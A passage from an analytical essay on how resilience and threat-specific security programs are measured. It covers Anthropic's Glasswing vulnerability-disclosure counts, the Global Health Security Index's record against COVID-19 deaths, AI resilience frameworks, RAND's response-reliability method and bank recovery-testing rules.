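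The choice of count also changes the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls it damning that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November, while the number of candidates grew by 11,813. But the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so by that count maintainers had fixed 208 more. In May, the dashboard listed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, as quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12% in just over five months.

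Even 12% is hard to interpret because so many of the reports are new. The ledger listed about 2,300 reported flaws in September and 5,100 in November. Anthropic updates it in batches, so some of the added flaws may have been reported well before they were listed, but many maintainers probably had only a few weeks to respond. A better measure would be how many of the serious flaws reported in one month had a fix 90 days later.

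Anthropic was already supposed to make flaws public after a 90-day deadline. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it acknowledges that some serious flaws passed that deadline without being published, and it gives their maintainers another 30 days. For flaws reported from January 2027, the deadline shortens to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, because other people's models increasingly find the same flaws. These are proper milestones, and anyone will be able to see whether Anthropic meets them. But the new policy excludes findings that no human has reviewed, which may include a large part of the 3,225 findings that went straight to maintainers.

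Outsiders can already check some of the ledger. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. When it later releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or that it matters.

Maintainers have the best information on that, and their assessments are less favorable than the headline counts. Among flaws that both had rated, Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were of low severity. Anthropic's figure of 94% confirmed as real is consistent with these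 results because it covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed and includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain some of its harsh tone. The ledger also omits the fixes that Glasswing's partners make in their own products. Anthropic reports in a project update that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These fixes could easily be the project's largest benefit, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check.

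### Five tests

The table compares the five programs on whether the goal is clearly defined, whether outsiders can check it, whether the result can be attributed to the program, how closely it is linked to harm, and how hard it is to game. The last row adds the preparedness ratings that US states give themselves, as an example of a general program.

| Program | Clearly defined | Checkable by outsiders | Attributable | Linked to harm | Hard to game |
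| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 2000 repairs | Yes, for a fixed list of systems | Mostly, through GAO | Yes for repairs, no for the quiet New Year | Disputed | No, agencies could shorten the list |
| DNA screening | Yes for coverage, partly for test orders | Yes, with permission to run tests | Yes, for a company's own score | Plausible but unmeasured | Yes, if test orders are unannounced |
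| 100-day vaccines | Mostly, apart from when the clock starts | Yes, but only in an outbreak | Weakly | Strong, based on models of Covid-19 | Mostly, since the dates are public |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Mostly |
| Glasswing | Partly, with two counts of fixes | Partly | Partly, since others find the same flaws | Plausible but unmeasured | No for candidates, mostly for patches |
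| State preparedness ratings | Partly | Rarely | No | Weak | No, states choose their own targets |

All five threat-specific programs do better than the state ratings, but none passes every test. DARPA's contest is the easiest to check and attribute because DARPA controlled everything in it, including the flaws. That control also makes it unlike real attacks. The vaccine goal has the strongest link to deaths, but reaching it depends on so many companies and governments that no funder could claim much of the credit. I expect most programs to face this trade-off, because the later steps on the way to harm involve more people than the program can control.

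### What a met milestone can hide

Glasswing shows that outputs can grow much faster than outcomes. Its models found candidates much faster than people could check them, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck. Finding more flaws then does little good, and it can do harm if false alarms take up time that maintainers need for real flaws. Since late October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public posts, because it was receiving so many.

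Once a patch exists, the hospital network still has to install it, and Anthropic notes that its count of patches doesn't guarantee that they are in wide use. The patch may also not work. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models from the first half of 2026 write patches for six serious flaws. The patches often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. The three work for the password company 1Password, and six difficult flaws are a small sample, but a program that counts AI-written patches would have counted many of these faulty patches as successes.

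Most of what happens after that can't be seen. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic. It took this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but it could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time. The effect is clearer in a few cases. In the international assessment, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mention reports that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws, directly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. A program could publish a count of such cases, although they would be a small and unrepresentative part of its effect.

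Attackers may also change route, as terrorists appear to have done after airports tightened security. A program can test for this by trying neighboring routes too, as the MIT researchers did when they also ordered from companies outside the consortium. For the hospital network, that would mean letting the testers steal data or trick staff over the phone after they fail to move between hospitals. This makes the test more expensive and the milestone less clear-cut, but it gives the network some evidence about how many blocked attackers would try something else.

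The most serious failure is a well-measured program aimed at the wrong threat. If movement between hospitals accounts for 4% of the network's risk rather than 40%, the same success in testing cuts total risk by less than 2%. Testing would not reveal this, because the testers start inside the network and don't measure how often criminals get in. In one of Glasswing's successes, Anthropic's model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, so a program judged only by the software it patched would have given that kind of attack no weight.

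Goodhart's law can make this problem worse across a whole portfolio. If funders favor programs with good milestones, money will move toward threats that are easy to measure, regardless of how much harm they do. For example, DNA orders and software flaws are much easier to count than a slow loss of trust in what people see online.

### How much of the advantage survives

Threat-specific programs still have a large advantage over general ones in measuring performance. Outsiders learned within months that Glasswing's fixes lagged far behind its discoveries, and they could use Anthropic's own records to debate the exact numbers. FEMA spent more than a decade and tens of billions of dollars without giving its critics anything comparable. In November, Anthropic also publicly lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates.

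Threat-specific programs have a much smaller advantage when it comes to measuring impact. A milestone shows how well a program blocks one step in a pathway, but estimating that pathway's share of total risk and predicting the attackers' next move still require judgment. Critics of general spending sometimes treat a precise target as if it settled those questions too. The Year 2000 repairs had the best counts of any of these programs, and people still disagree about what would have happened without them.

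Some of the advantage of threat-specific programs comes from testing definite tasks, which general programs can also do. Restoring patient records within 48 hours is a general capacity, but it is as testable as blocking a DNA order because both tasks have a known right answer. Narrow programs find such tasks more easily because they can derive them from a specific pathway to harm. General programs will find the fewest for threats that nobody has named, since nobody can specify in advance what a successful response would be.

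## Scoring preparedness with indicators and indices

When nobody can specify what a successful response would look like, evaluators often score the conditions that should help with almost any response, such as hospital beds, trained staff and a competent government. They usually combine these indicators into a composite index, which gives each country, city or company a single number. Indices appeal to people who fund general resilience because they cover many threats at once and can be calculated before a disaster happens. But a high score is only useful if high scorers suffer less harm, and nobody has checked whether they do for most indices.

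### How to build an index

Suppose researchers want to rank countries by how well they would withstand AI-assisted cyberattacks. They start by defining the concept, perhaps as the ability to keep essential services running during an attack. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so they choose proxies, such as how quickly organizations install software patches, how many security specialists the country has, and how good its incident response team is. The proxies come in different units, so the researchers normalize them, often with this formula:

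score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Then they give each score a weight and add up the results.

The choices made at each of these steps can change the outcome. With this formula, a country's score depends on which other countries are in the index. If the best country has 5 hospital beds per 1,000 people and the worst has none, a country with 2.5 beds scores 50. If a country with 10 beds then joins the index, the score for a country with 2.5 beds falls to 25.

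The weights can decide who comes first, as in this invented example:

| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patching | 80 | 50 |
| Specialists | 40 | 70 |
| Incident response | 50 | 55 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| **Total with half the weight on patching** | 62.5 | 56.3 |

Country B scores higher when the three indicators are weighted equally, at about 33% each, and Country A scores higher when patching counts for half. If the other two indicators split the remaining weight evenly, A overtakes B once patching counts for more than about 37%. Hardly anyone could defend a weight of 33% over 38% on the evidence, but that choice determines which country ranks as better prepared.

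The best way to choose weights is to give more weight to the indicators that predicted the damage from past attacks, which requires a good record of those attacks. Without one, index builders have to rely on judgment, even if they weight all the indicators equally. If all three indicators mostly reflect how rich a country is, the index will mostly measure wealth rather than preparedness.

Adding scores also assumes that a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. A country that detects every attack (100) but has nobody to respond (0) gets an average of 50, although its detection is useless. Some index builders multiply the scores and take a root instead, which would give this country √(100 × 0) = 0. This makes more sense when the parts depend on each other, as early warning and response do.

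### A framework for countries

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to AI in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They argue that tests of an AI model reveal little about how much harm it will do, because the harm also depends on the society that uses it. They sort their indicators into three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm. Coping capacity covers the resources a society can use right after a shock, and adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk over the longer term.

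They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response. That definition would not have overlapped with coping capacity, but they decided the counterfactual would be too hard to measure.

The prototype covers two kinds of attack. Its indicators include:

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Hospital capacity; population health; presence of terrorist groups; availability of weapons materials |
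| Coping capacity | Incident tracking and response; number of security professionals; patching rates | Emergency plans; stockpiles of medicines; trained responders and specialists |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards; AI tools for defense | DNA order screening; monitoring and sharing of threats; AI-based early warning |

A few other vulnerability indicators apply to both columns, such as income per person, tax revenue as a share of the economy, and the strength of democracy. These are the most general part of the framework. Gandhi and colleagues also considered a category for loss of control over AI, but left it out because the concepts were too undeveloped to measure.

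They tried the prototype on Australia, using public data, but couldn't tell whether the results were good because they had not defined how much resilience would be enough or collected the same data for other countries. The hospital network can check whether it meets its 48-hour target for restoring records, but they had no such standard for judging Australia's score of 66.7 out of 100 for emergency planning.

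Many of the sources were rankings, which provide a comparison but not a standard. Australia ranks second for its oversight of biological research that could be misused, but it scores only 50 out of 100 and doesn't require companies that sell DNA to screen orders. That gap helps an attacker who wants to buy a pathogen's DNA there, regardless of Australia's rank.

Proxies for the same thing can also give conflicting results. Australia ranks fifth on one global health system score, but it has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. It is in the top tier of a United Nations agency's cybersecurity index, but only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. An index builder could reasonably choose either proxy from each pair, and so make Australia look strong or weak.

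Some of the proxies are poor. The trial estimated the number of security professionals from Australia's 1.8 million accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, although most of the account holders probably don't work in security. One of the entries on the country's plan for chemical and biological incidents is a grade of B− from the AI model Claude.

Gandhi and colleagues wisely did not calculate an overall score. Their most useful results are specific gaps, such as the missing DNA screening rule and the government bodies that don't follow their own security requirements. In a small survey of hospitals in Queensland, only two of six had held chemical or biological training in the past year. These findings don't depend on how indicators are weighted, and a government can act on them.

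Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI developers might set safeguards partly according to each country's resilience, which would be a riskier use of the results. A model with some hacking ability might then get less attention where cyber defenses are strong. But a criminal in a well-defended country could use the model against hospitals in a poorly defended one. A mistakenly high score would also lead developers to weaken safeguards where people need them. Gandhi and colleagues call the framework a preliminary input to risk assessment, and for this purpose it should stay one until someone shows that the scores predict harm.

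### A version for companies

Simons and colleagues, who warned that resilience could become an empty buzzword, offer a more definite alternative. They adapted the country framework to measure what a company adds to society's resilience, or takes away from it, when it sells AI agents. They based most of their indicators on recommendations from a center at the University of California, Berkeley, and tried them on 21 public documents from Microsoft.

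| Category | The 16 indicators | Findings for Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | Reach of the company's agents; their autonomy; human-like marketing; limits on use | Ambitious plans for "digital workers"; many sensitive uses lead to internal review instead of a ban |
| Coping capacity | Ways to stop an agent; activity logs; human review of risky decisions; repair of harm | Strong on logs; no commitment to emergency shutdown or to compensating people whom agents harm |
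| Adaptive capacity | Agent identities; incident disclosure; rewards for finding flaws; risk thresholds; capability tests; outside testers; defensive tools; controls for customers | Strong on identities, capability tests and defensive tools; thin on incident disclosure |

Coverage was strongest where resilience matched Microsoft's product strategy. For example, the company sells tools that give each agent an identity and control what it can do, so its documents describe them at length. Coverage was weaker where a commitment could cost the company money or restrict its freedom, as with firm limits on which models it will release. The pattern is plausible, and Simons and colleagues expect to find it at other companies with similar incentives, though they acknowledge that evidence from one company can't establish it.

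The choice of documents probably exaggerates the pattern. Eight of the 21 were posts on Microsoft's security blog, where one would expect many mentions of security products. A sample of only formal policies might show a smaller gap between products and commitments.

The researchers first searched for 306 keywords, then read every match and kept 142 excerpts that fitted an indicator. Reading the matches was essential because the number of excerpts is a very poor guide to what a company has promised. Risk thresholds had the most excerpts (25), but Microsoft's policy allows it to deploy even models in its "critical" risk tier after further review. Repair of harm came fourth (15), mostly because security engineers use the word "remediation" for fixing software.

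Simons and colleagues suggest that future scorecards based on the framework could show the percentage of recommended actions a company covers. Companies would then have a reason to write more about each action, much as aid donors could get more projects accepted as climate adaptation by describing them at greater length. A scorecard would be harder to game if it counted only commitments that an outsider could catch the company breaking.

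Even a careful reading covers only what a company discloses. Microsoft may have emergency shutdown procedures that it doesn't publish, and it may not follow all the procedures it does publish. Simons and colleagues treat a missing measure as less likely to exist than a published one, which is reasonable for Microsoft because it publishes so much about AI governance, but would be unfair to a small company that does good work and rarely writes about it. They also leave for later the basic checks of whether different readers would code the documents the same way and whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents.

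### Did the health index predict COVID-19 deaths?

About ten of the figures in the Australian trial came from the Global Health Security Index, so the trial's results for biological attacks are only as reliable as that index. The index, published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative and partners, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on 37 indicators in six categories. It first appeared in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world and gave it a more thorough test than most indices ever get.

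The early results were poor. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) compared the scores with reported deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020, and found a weak positive correlation of 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1. A good index would have a negative correlation, with fewer deaths in countries that scored higher.

It was too early to draw conclusions. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) followed the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom for longer. Among them, the correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, disappeared by the end of 2020, and had reached −0.55 by July 2021. An evaluator could therefore have judged the index harmful, useless or valuable, depending on the date of the evaluation.

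Reported deaths also make well-prepared countries look worse than they were. Countries with good laboratories and death records score higher on the index and find more of their COVID-19 deaths. Rich countries, which tend to score well, have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) shows how the link between preparedness scores and deaths changes as researchers correct for each bias. The estimates adjust for national income and cover the first 300 days after a country's first reported case. A score 10 points higher was associated with 3% more reported deaths, but with 7% fewer deaths after a correction for missing deaths and about 10% fewer after a further correction for age. Even the last estimate is barely distinguishable from zero.

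Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made similar corrections for 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, which include COVID-19 deaths that nobody diagnosed. For each country they calculated

mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected for a population of that age

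The expected number of deaths comes from applying American COVID-19 death rates for each age group to the country's population. If two countries each have 10,000 excess deaths, but the expected number is 5,000 in the younger country and 20,000 in the older one, their ratios of excess to expected deaths are 2.0 and 0.5. By this measure, the older country did four times as well.

The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age correction and −0.39 after it. After adjustment for national income, the mortality ratio was 0.21 lower for each additional 5 points on the index. The world average ratio was 1.79. Ledesma and colleagues conclude that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths.

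That result depends on whose estimates of excess deaths one uses. Ledesma and colleagues took theirs from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research center at the University of Washington. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist, the link disappeared. Many poor countries don't have reliable death records, so all three organizations fill the gaps with statistical models. For countries that score below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as WHO's.

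Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too much on reported deaths. They may be right, since a postmortem study in Zambia found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. Three of the eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but the paper reports the result that undermines its conclusion along with the one that supports it. Better death records are still needed to show which model is correct, and the countries that matter most here have the worst records.

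*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) also used IHME's figures, for 177 countries, but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and how widely the virus spread or how many infected people died. It adjusted for many more conditions, including altitude, population density and body weight. By contrast, countries where people trusted one another and their government had lower infection rates, as did those with less corruption. If the link with trust is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 40% of infections. But causation is far from certain, because trusting societies differ from others in many ways.

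### What the index may really measure

Rich countries tend to score higher on the index and also have better hospitals, steadier governments and more money for emergencies. The scores might therefore predict deaths even if none of the preparations they measure saved lives.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 59 countries with complete monthly death records, which avoids most of the dispute over modeled deaths. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. But among advanced economies alone, and among emerging economies alone, the link was not statistically significant in most years. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index indicates a country's general capacity better than it predicts deaths among similar countries.

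This is probably the best interpretation of the evidence so far, though the test could have missed a modest benefit. Splitting 59 countries into two groups left few in each, and requiring complete death records excluded most of the poorest countries, where basic preparations might help the most.

The index's components support the same interpretation. In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, the score for government effectiveness correlated at −0.60 with the mortality ratio, compared with −0.27 for emergency planning, −0.12 for exercising those plans, and −0.03 for emergency response operations. Government effectiveness belongs to the "risk environment" category, which also covers factors such as inequality and infrastructure. Only this category still predicted lower mortality with the WHO and Economist figures.

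The parts of the index that best predicted deaths are also the ones a preparedness grant can change least. A country can raise its score within a year by writing an emergency plan, but the plan won't give it an effective government. The United States had the highest score in the world, yet 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the study had lower mortality ratios. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this partly to conflicting state policies, mixed messages to the public and rules that delayed testing.

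Defenders of the index point out that its designers meant it to list plans and resources, not to predict how a country would perform in a crisis. That is a fair defense, but it rules out using a higher score as evidence that a program has saved lives. The same applies to the AI framework that borrows from the index. Australia's high scores for biological preparedness may mostly show that it is rich and well governed.

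### Testing indices on more frequent disasters

Hurricanes and floods provide a better test than pandemics because they strike some American counties every year. In *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (2017), Laura Bakkensen of the University of Arizona and three colleagues compared scores from five leading US indices (three of resilience and two of vulnerability) with property damage, deaths and disaster declarations in the southeastern United States.

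Four of the five indices predicted damage in the expected direction, but only three did so for deaths and for declarations. This record is better than the health index's and shows that scores can contain real information. But an official who picked one of these respected indices without checking could easily have chosen one that failed for the outcome she cared about. Declarations are the weakest of the three outcome measures because they depend on political decisions as well as damage.

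Tests like this are still uncommon. Gu, Dillard and Gerst note in *Assessment of community resilience frameworks* that researchers don't agree on how to validate a resilience index. The usual method compares places at one point in time, so it can show that counties with high scores suffer less, but not that raising a county's score would reduce its losses. To learn that, researchers would have to follow counties whose scores changed and see whether their losses changed too.

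Researchers could test AI resilience indices in a similar way for the kinds of harm that happen often. They could score a few hundred hospitals on their cyber defenses, wait two years, and check whether those with higher scores had shorter outages when criminals attacked. They would have to publish the scores and weights before seeing the results, because with enough indicators some combination will always fit the past. A good result would support using the index for ordinary ransomware, but it would be much weaker evidence that the index works for an attack that shuts down a whole country's hospitals.

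### Choosing indicators in Belém

Index builders can have problems long before they have a score to test, because governments and companies want a say in how others will measure them. The largest recent attempt to agree on resilience indicators was in climate policy. In 2023, countries set 11 broad targets for adapting to climate change, in areas such as water, food and health, and gave themselves two years to find indicators for them.

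Governments and other organizations proposed more than 9,000 indicators. A group of 78 experts cut these to 490, mostly by removing duplicates and proposals that didn't fit the targets, and then to 100 by September 2025. At the climate summit in Belém, Brazil, that November, negotiators reduced the list to 59 and reworded many of the remaining indicators. Countries adopted them as voluntary measures and agreed that they should not serve as a basis for comparing countries.

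Several delegations, including those of the European Union, Panama and Sierra Leone, objected at the closing session. Critics said the late changes had made many of the indicators unclear or impossible to measure. Many African governments had wanted two more years to work on the list. They worried, among other things, that indicators about national budgets would shift the cost of adaptation onto poor countries or become conditions for receiving aid. The summit set up another two-year process to improve the indicators.

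The African concern is reasonable, since a country with little money can look bad on a spending indicator through no fault of its own. The compromise avoids the problem of weights, because nobody will combine the 59 indicators into one score. But it recreates the problem Gandhi and colleagues had with Australia. Each government will report its own figures, much as US states rate their own preparedness, and outsiders will have no agreed standard or comparison for judging them.

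AI companies and governments have barely begun to negotiate over resilience indicators. The Microsoft study suggests that few companies would object to an indicator that counts security tools, but many would have reasons to resist or weaken one that required them to disclose every serious incident or to name a level of risk at which they would stop a release.

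## Measuring performance with drills and recovery tests

Most of the indicators in these negotiations count what a country or company has, such as plans, staff or budgets. An evaluator can instead put a system under stress and measure what it does. Supplies, for example, only help if somebody can deliver them. RAND gave the example of a relief plan that depends on a single road and one source of vehicles. An evaluator might discover that weakness by trying to deliver the supplies, but would not find it by counting boxes in the warehouse.

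### How much function is lost, and for how long

In 2003 the earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed measuring resilience by how much function a community loses in a disaster and how long it takes to get it back. If Q(t) is the percentage of normal function at time t, and the disruption lasts from t₀ to t₁, then

resilience loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

Suppose an attack cuts a hospital to 40% of its normal function and it recovers steadily over ten days. On a graph, the lost function forms a triangle 60 percentage points high and ten days long. Its area is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percent-days, the same loss as closing the hospital completely for three days. Halving either the initial damage or the recovery time, with the other unchanged, would cut the loss to 150 percent-days, so stronger defenses and faster repairs can improve the measure equally.

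The area doesn't show the shape of the loss. A 20% drop that takes a month to recover from fully also adds up to 300 percent-days, but most emergency patients would be safer with that than with a 60% drop. Repairs also may not start right away. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later version that replaces the triangle with a trapezoid. If the hospital stays at 40% for four days while engineers work out how the attackers got in, and then recovers over ten days, the loss is 4 × 60 + 300 = 540 percent-days. Almost half of that comes from the four days before repairs begin, and a program that paid only for faster repairs wouldn't reduce that part.

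Engineers also use a score between 0 and 1, which *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) defines as the area under the actual performance curve divided by the area under the expected one. This makes different systems easier to compare, but the score depends on the period measured. The hospital that lost 300 percent-days scores 0.70 over ten days and 0.90 over thirty. The score also depends on what counts as "normal function". The hospital could count planned operations, emergency patients or available records, and each would give a different curve. Evaluators therefore have to fix both the function and the period before the test, so that the hospital can't pick the ones that make it look best.

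A curve describes only one event, and the next event may go worse. *Network resilience* (2020) includes a measure that allows for this by giving the probability that the initial loss and the recovery time both stay below set maximums. For the hospital network, that might be the chance that a hospital keeps at least 70% of its function and restores its records within 48 hours. Estimating that chance requires working out what could go wrong.

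### How to calculate response reliability

*Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* (Jackson, Faith and Willis, 2010) adapts a method that engineers use to find weak points in machines. The goal was to quantify Jackson's earlier idea of response reliability by estimating how likely a system is to perform at or above a given level in a real emergency.

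An invented example illustrates the method. A local agency has 300 responders who must give people a medical treatment within a fixed time. Each can treat about five people, so the agency should be able to treat about 1,500.

The first step is to map the system. Somebody has to notify the agency, send staff to a staging area where the supplies are, and set up a command. Operators then take calls and assess each caller's needs, and responders travel to the patients and treat them. Leaving out which organization does each job makes it easier to see where one organization depends on another.

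Next, the analysts list the failure modes, or the ways each part could break down. They estimate how likely each failure is, either from past emergencies or by asking people with experience. Finally, they estimate what it would do to the whole response. Some failures stop the response and others only slow it down, and it matters whether they happen at the start or partway through. The example has ten failure modes, including these:

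| Failure | Chance | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody replaced the supplies in the staging area | 0.5% | Stops the response before it starts |
| Members of the public disrupt the staging area | 1.5% | Stops the response partway through |
| People who don't need help flood the phone lines | 7.5% | Cuts capacity by 15% |
| Some responders are unavailable | 7.5% | Cuts capacity by 7.5% |
| A key leader is traveling | 3.5% | Slows five functions, by 3% to 15% each |

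The analysts then simulated 1,000 responses on a computer. In each one, the program randomly drew which failures happened and when, then counted the patients treated. The reliability curve shows, for each number of patients who need help, the share of simulated responses that treated at least that many.

Different failures change the curve in different ways. A 10% chance that the response never starts lowers the whole curve by 10 percentage points, because it ruins small responses as well as large ones. A failure that slows treatment by 10% matters only when the emergency needs nearly all of the agency's capacity. With all ten failure modes, the agency is almost certain to cope with up to 1,000 patients. Its reliability stays above 90% at 1,200 to 1,300 patients, then drops steeply. This may be why so many response systems seem to work well until a very large disaster.

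The area under the curve is the number of patients the agency can expect to treat, which is 1,382, compared with 1,448 if nothing went wrong. RAND used this number to compare ways of spending money. Making sure a traveling leader didn't disrupt the response added 19 patients, the most of any single repair tested. Increasing the treatment rate by just under 2% added 33. So in a system that already works well, buying more capacity can be better than fixing faults.

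The answer reversed when the analysts made the failures five times as likely and five times as severe (apart from those that already stopped the response completely). The expected number of patients fell to 549, and fixing the overloaded phone lines helped almost six times as much as the extra capacity. An inventory would look the same for both agencies, so a funder couldn't use it to determine which one needs more supplies and which needs its phones fixed.

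A large stockpile may not help if a response can fail in many ways. Suppose a response has ten independent failure modes, each with a 5% chance of occurring, and any one of them would prevent full performance. The chance that none occurs is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Doubling the stockpile doesn't change that unless the extra supplies make one of the failures less likely or let responders work around it.

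Independence is a strong assumption, especially when there is an attacker. If the same cause always triggers all ten failures together, the chance of full performance rises to 95%, but in the other 5% of cases everything fails at once. Criminals who lock a hospital's records try to cause this kind of joint failure by destroying the backups first. An analyst who estimated the probabilities of the two failures separately and multiplied them would badly underestimate the chance of losing both the records and the backups.

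### What happened with real data

Jackson and colleagues tried the method on a realistic emergency by mapping the response to a large chlorine leak and listing more than 250 failure modes. They then looked for these in 70 after-action reports, which agencies and investigators write after an emergency. The reports covered 65 operations, nearly all of them real emergencies.

The search turned up 1,213 failures. About 18% involved setting up and running the emergency operations center, and 15% involved communications. The most common single failure, with 56 cases, was sending people or equipment without the right gear or training for the job. These counts are useful for deciding what to practice, but they weren't enough to draw a reliability curve, because the reports rarely recorded how a failure had affected the response. For example, one report on a chemical tank explosion in Louisiana records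 that a sheriff's deputy held up the emergency coordinator at a ferry crossing, but not whether her late arrival made any difference.

The same problem arose in a closer study of one case, a 2005 train crash in Graniteville, South Carolina, that released at least 40 tons of chlorine and killed nine people. The analysts found 68 failures in three reports on the response and had to rate their severity with rules of thumb, such as treating anything a report described as "chaotic" as serious. They judged almost 60% of the failures minor or negligible, and only three capable of ending the response.

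The counts are also a poor guide to how likely each failure is. The analysts used whatever reports they could get, and the number of failures per incident ranged from one or two to more than 150, probably in part because some report writers looked more thoroughly than others. An agency that investigates its mistakes honestly will seem less reliable than one that writes a brief report. The two people who coded the reports also disagreed often at first and had to settle on broader rules.

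RAND suggests a cheap improvement, which is for these reports to include an estimate of how serious each failure was. FEMA paid for this research in 2010, but later audits show that the agency was still far from measuring the results of its grants.

The hospital network could collect better data than RAND had, because it doesn't have to wait for emergencies. Its engineers could restore one department's records from backup every week, on a separate copy of the system, and write down each failure and how many hours of delay it caused. After a year they would have about 50 observations of the most important step in their plan. They would still need a few larger exercises to find problems between steps, such as a restored database that the nurses can't log in to.

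### Making the tests compulsory

Some fields already have mandatory performance measures. RAND cites a US standard that requires professional fire departments to arrive within set times on at least 90% of deployments to fires. Fires are common enough that a department can calculate its score from ordinary calls. Banks rarely suffer a disabling cyberattack, so their regulators require them to simulate one.

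Since March 2022, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have required banks and insurers in Britain to identify their important services, such as paying salaries or settling claims, and to set an impact tolerance for each. This is the most disruption the firm considers tolerable, and it usually includes a time limit. Firms had until March 2025 to show they could stay within these tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

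An impact tolerance is a recovery milestone that applies to a service whatever caused the outage, which makes it one of the best models for making general resilience testable. Firms set their own tolerances, much as US states set their own preparedness targets, but supervisors can challenge one that looks too easy to meet.

A time limit can also encourage organizations to restore a service too early. In 2022 the Bank of England asked firms how they would handle corrupted data in a payments system, where the goal was to complete payments by the end of the day. It found that restarting payments that quickly could sometimes do more harm than waiting until the data were clean. A hospital that restored its records in 47 hours without checking the drug doses would have the same problem. The test should therefore record both when the service comes back and whether it is correct.

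The Bank has also run a program of simulated attacks, called CBEST, since 2014. Specialists study the criminals and governments most likely to target a particular firm, then imitate their methods against its live systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes similar testing compulsory. Most financial firms must test the systems behind their critical functions every year. Those that regulators select must also face a simulated attack, normally at least every three years. A few people at the firm know about the attack, but the security staff who have to notice and stop it are not told. The attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks.

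These tests are much harder to stage-manage than a drill announced in advance, but outsiders learn little from them. The Bank of England publishes common weaknesses without naming the firms, and the certificate issued after a DORA test confirms that the firm carried out the test properly, not that its defenses held. There are good reasons to keep the details of a successful break-in secret, but they are much weaker for the number of hours it took to restore a service, which is the figure a funder of resilience would most want to compare.

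The existence of a testing rule also doesn't show that banks now recover faster. To find that out, regulators would have to compare recovery times from real outages before and after the rules, but the threat has changed a lot in the meantime.

### Seven days, one day, seven days

Public health officials can measure their performance in real outbreaks against the 7-1-7 target, which Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and colleagues proposed in 2021. Health systems should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible authorities within one day, and complete seven early actions within another seven days. These actions include investigating the outbreak, confirming the disease in a laboratory and starting control measures. According to Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded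 knowledge*, the target was meant to measure how quickly a country handled its last outbreak, because earlier frameworks had only assessed whether it had things like laboratories.

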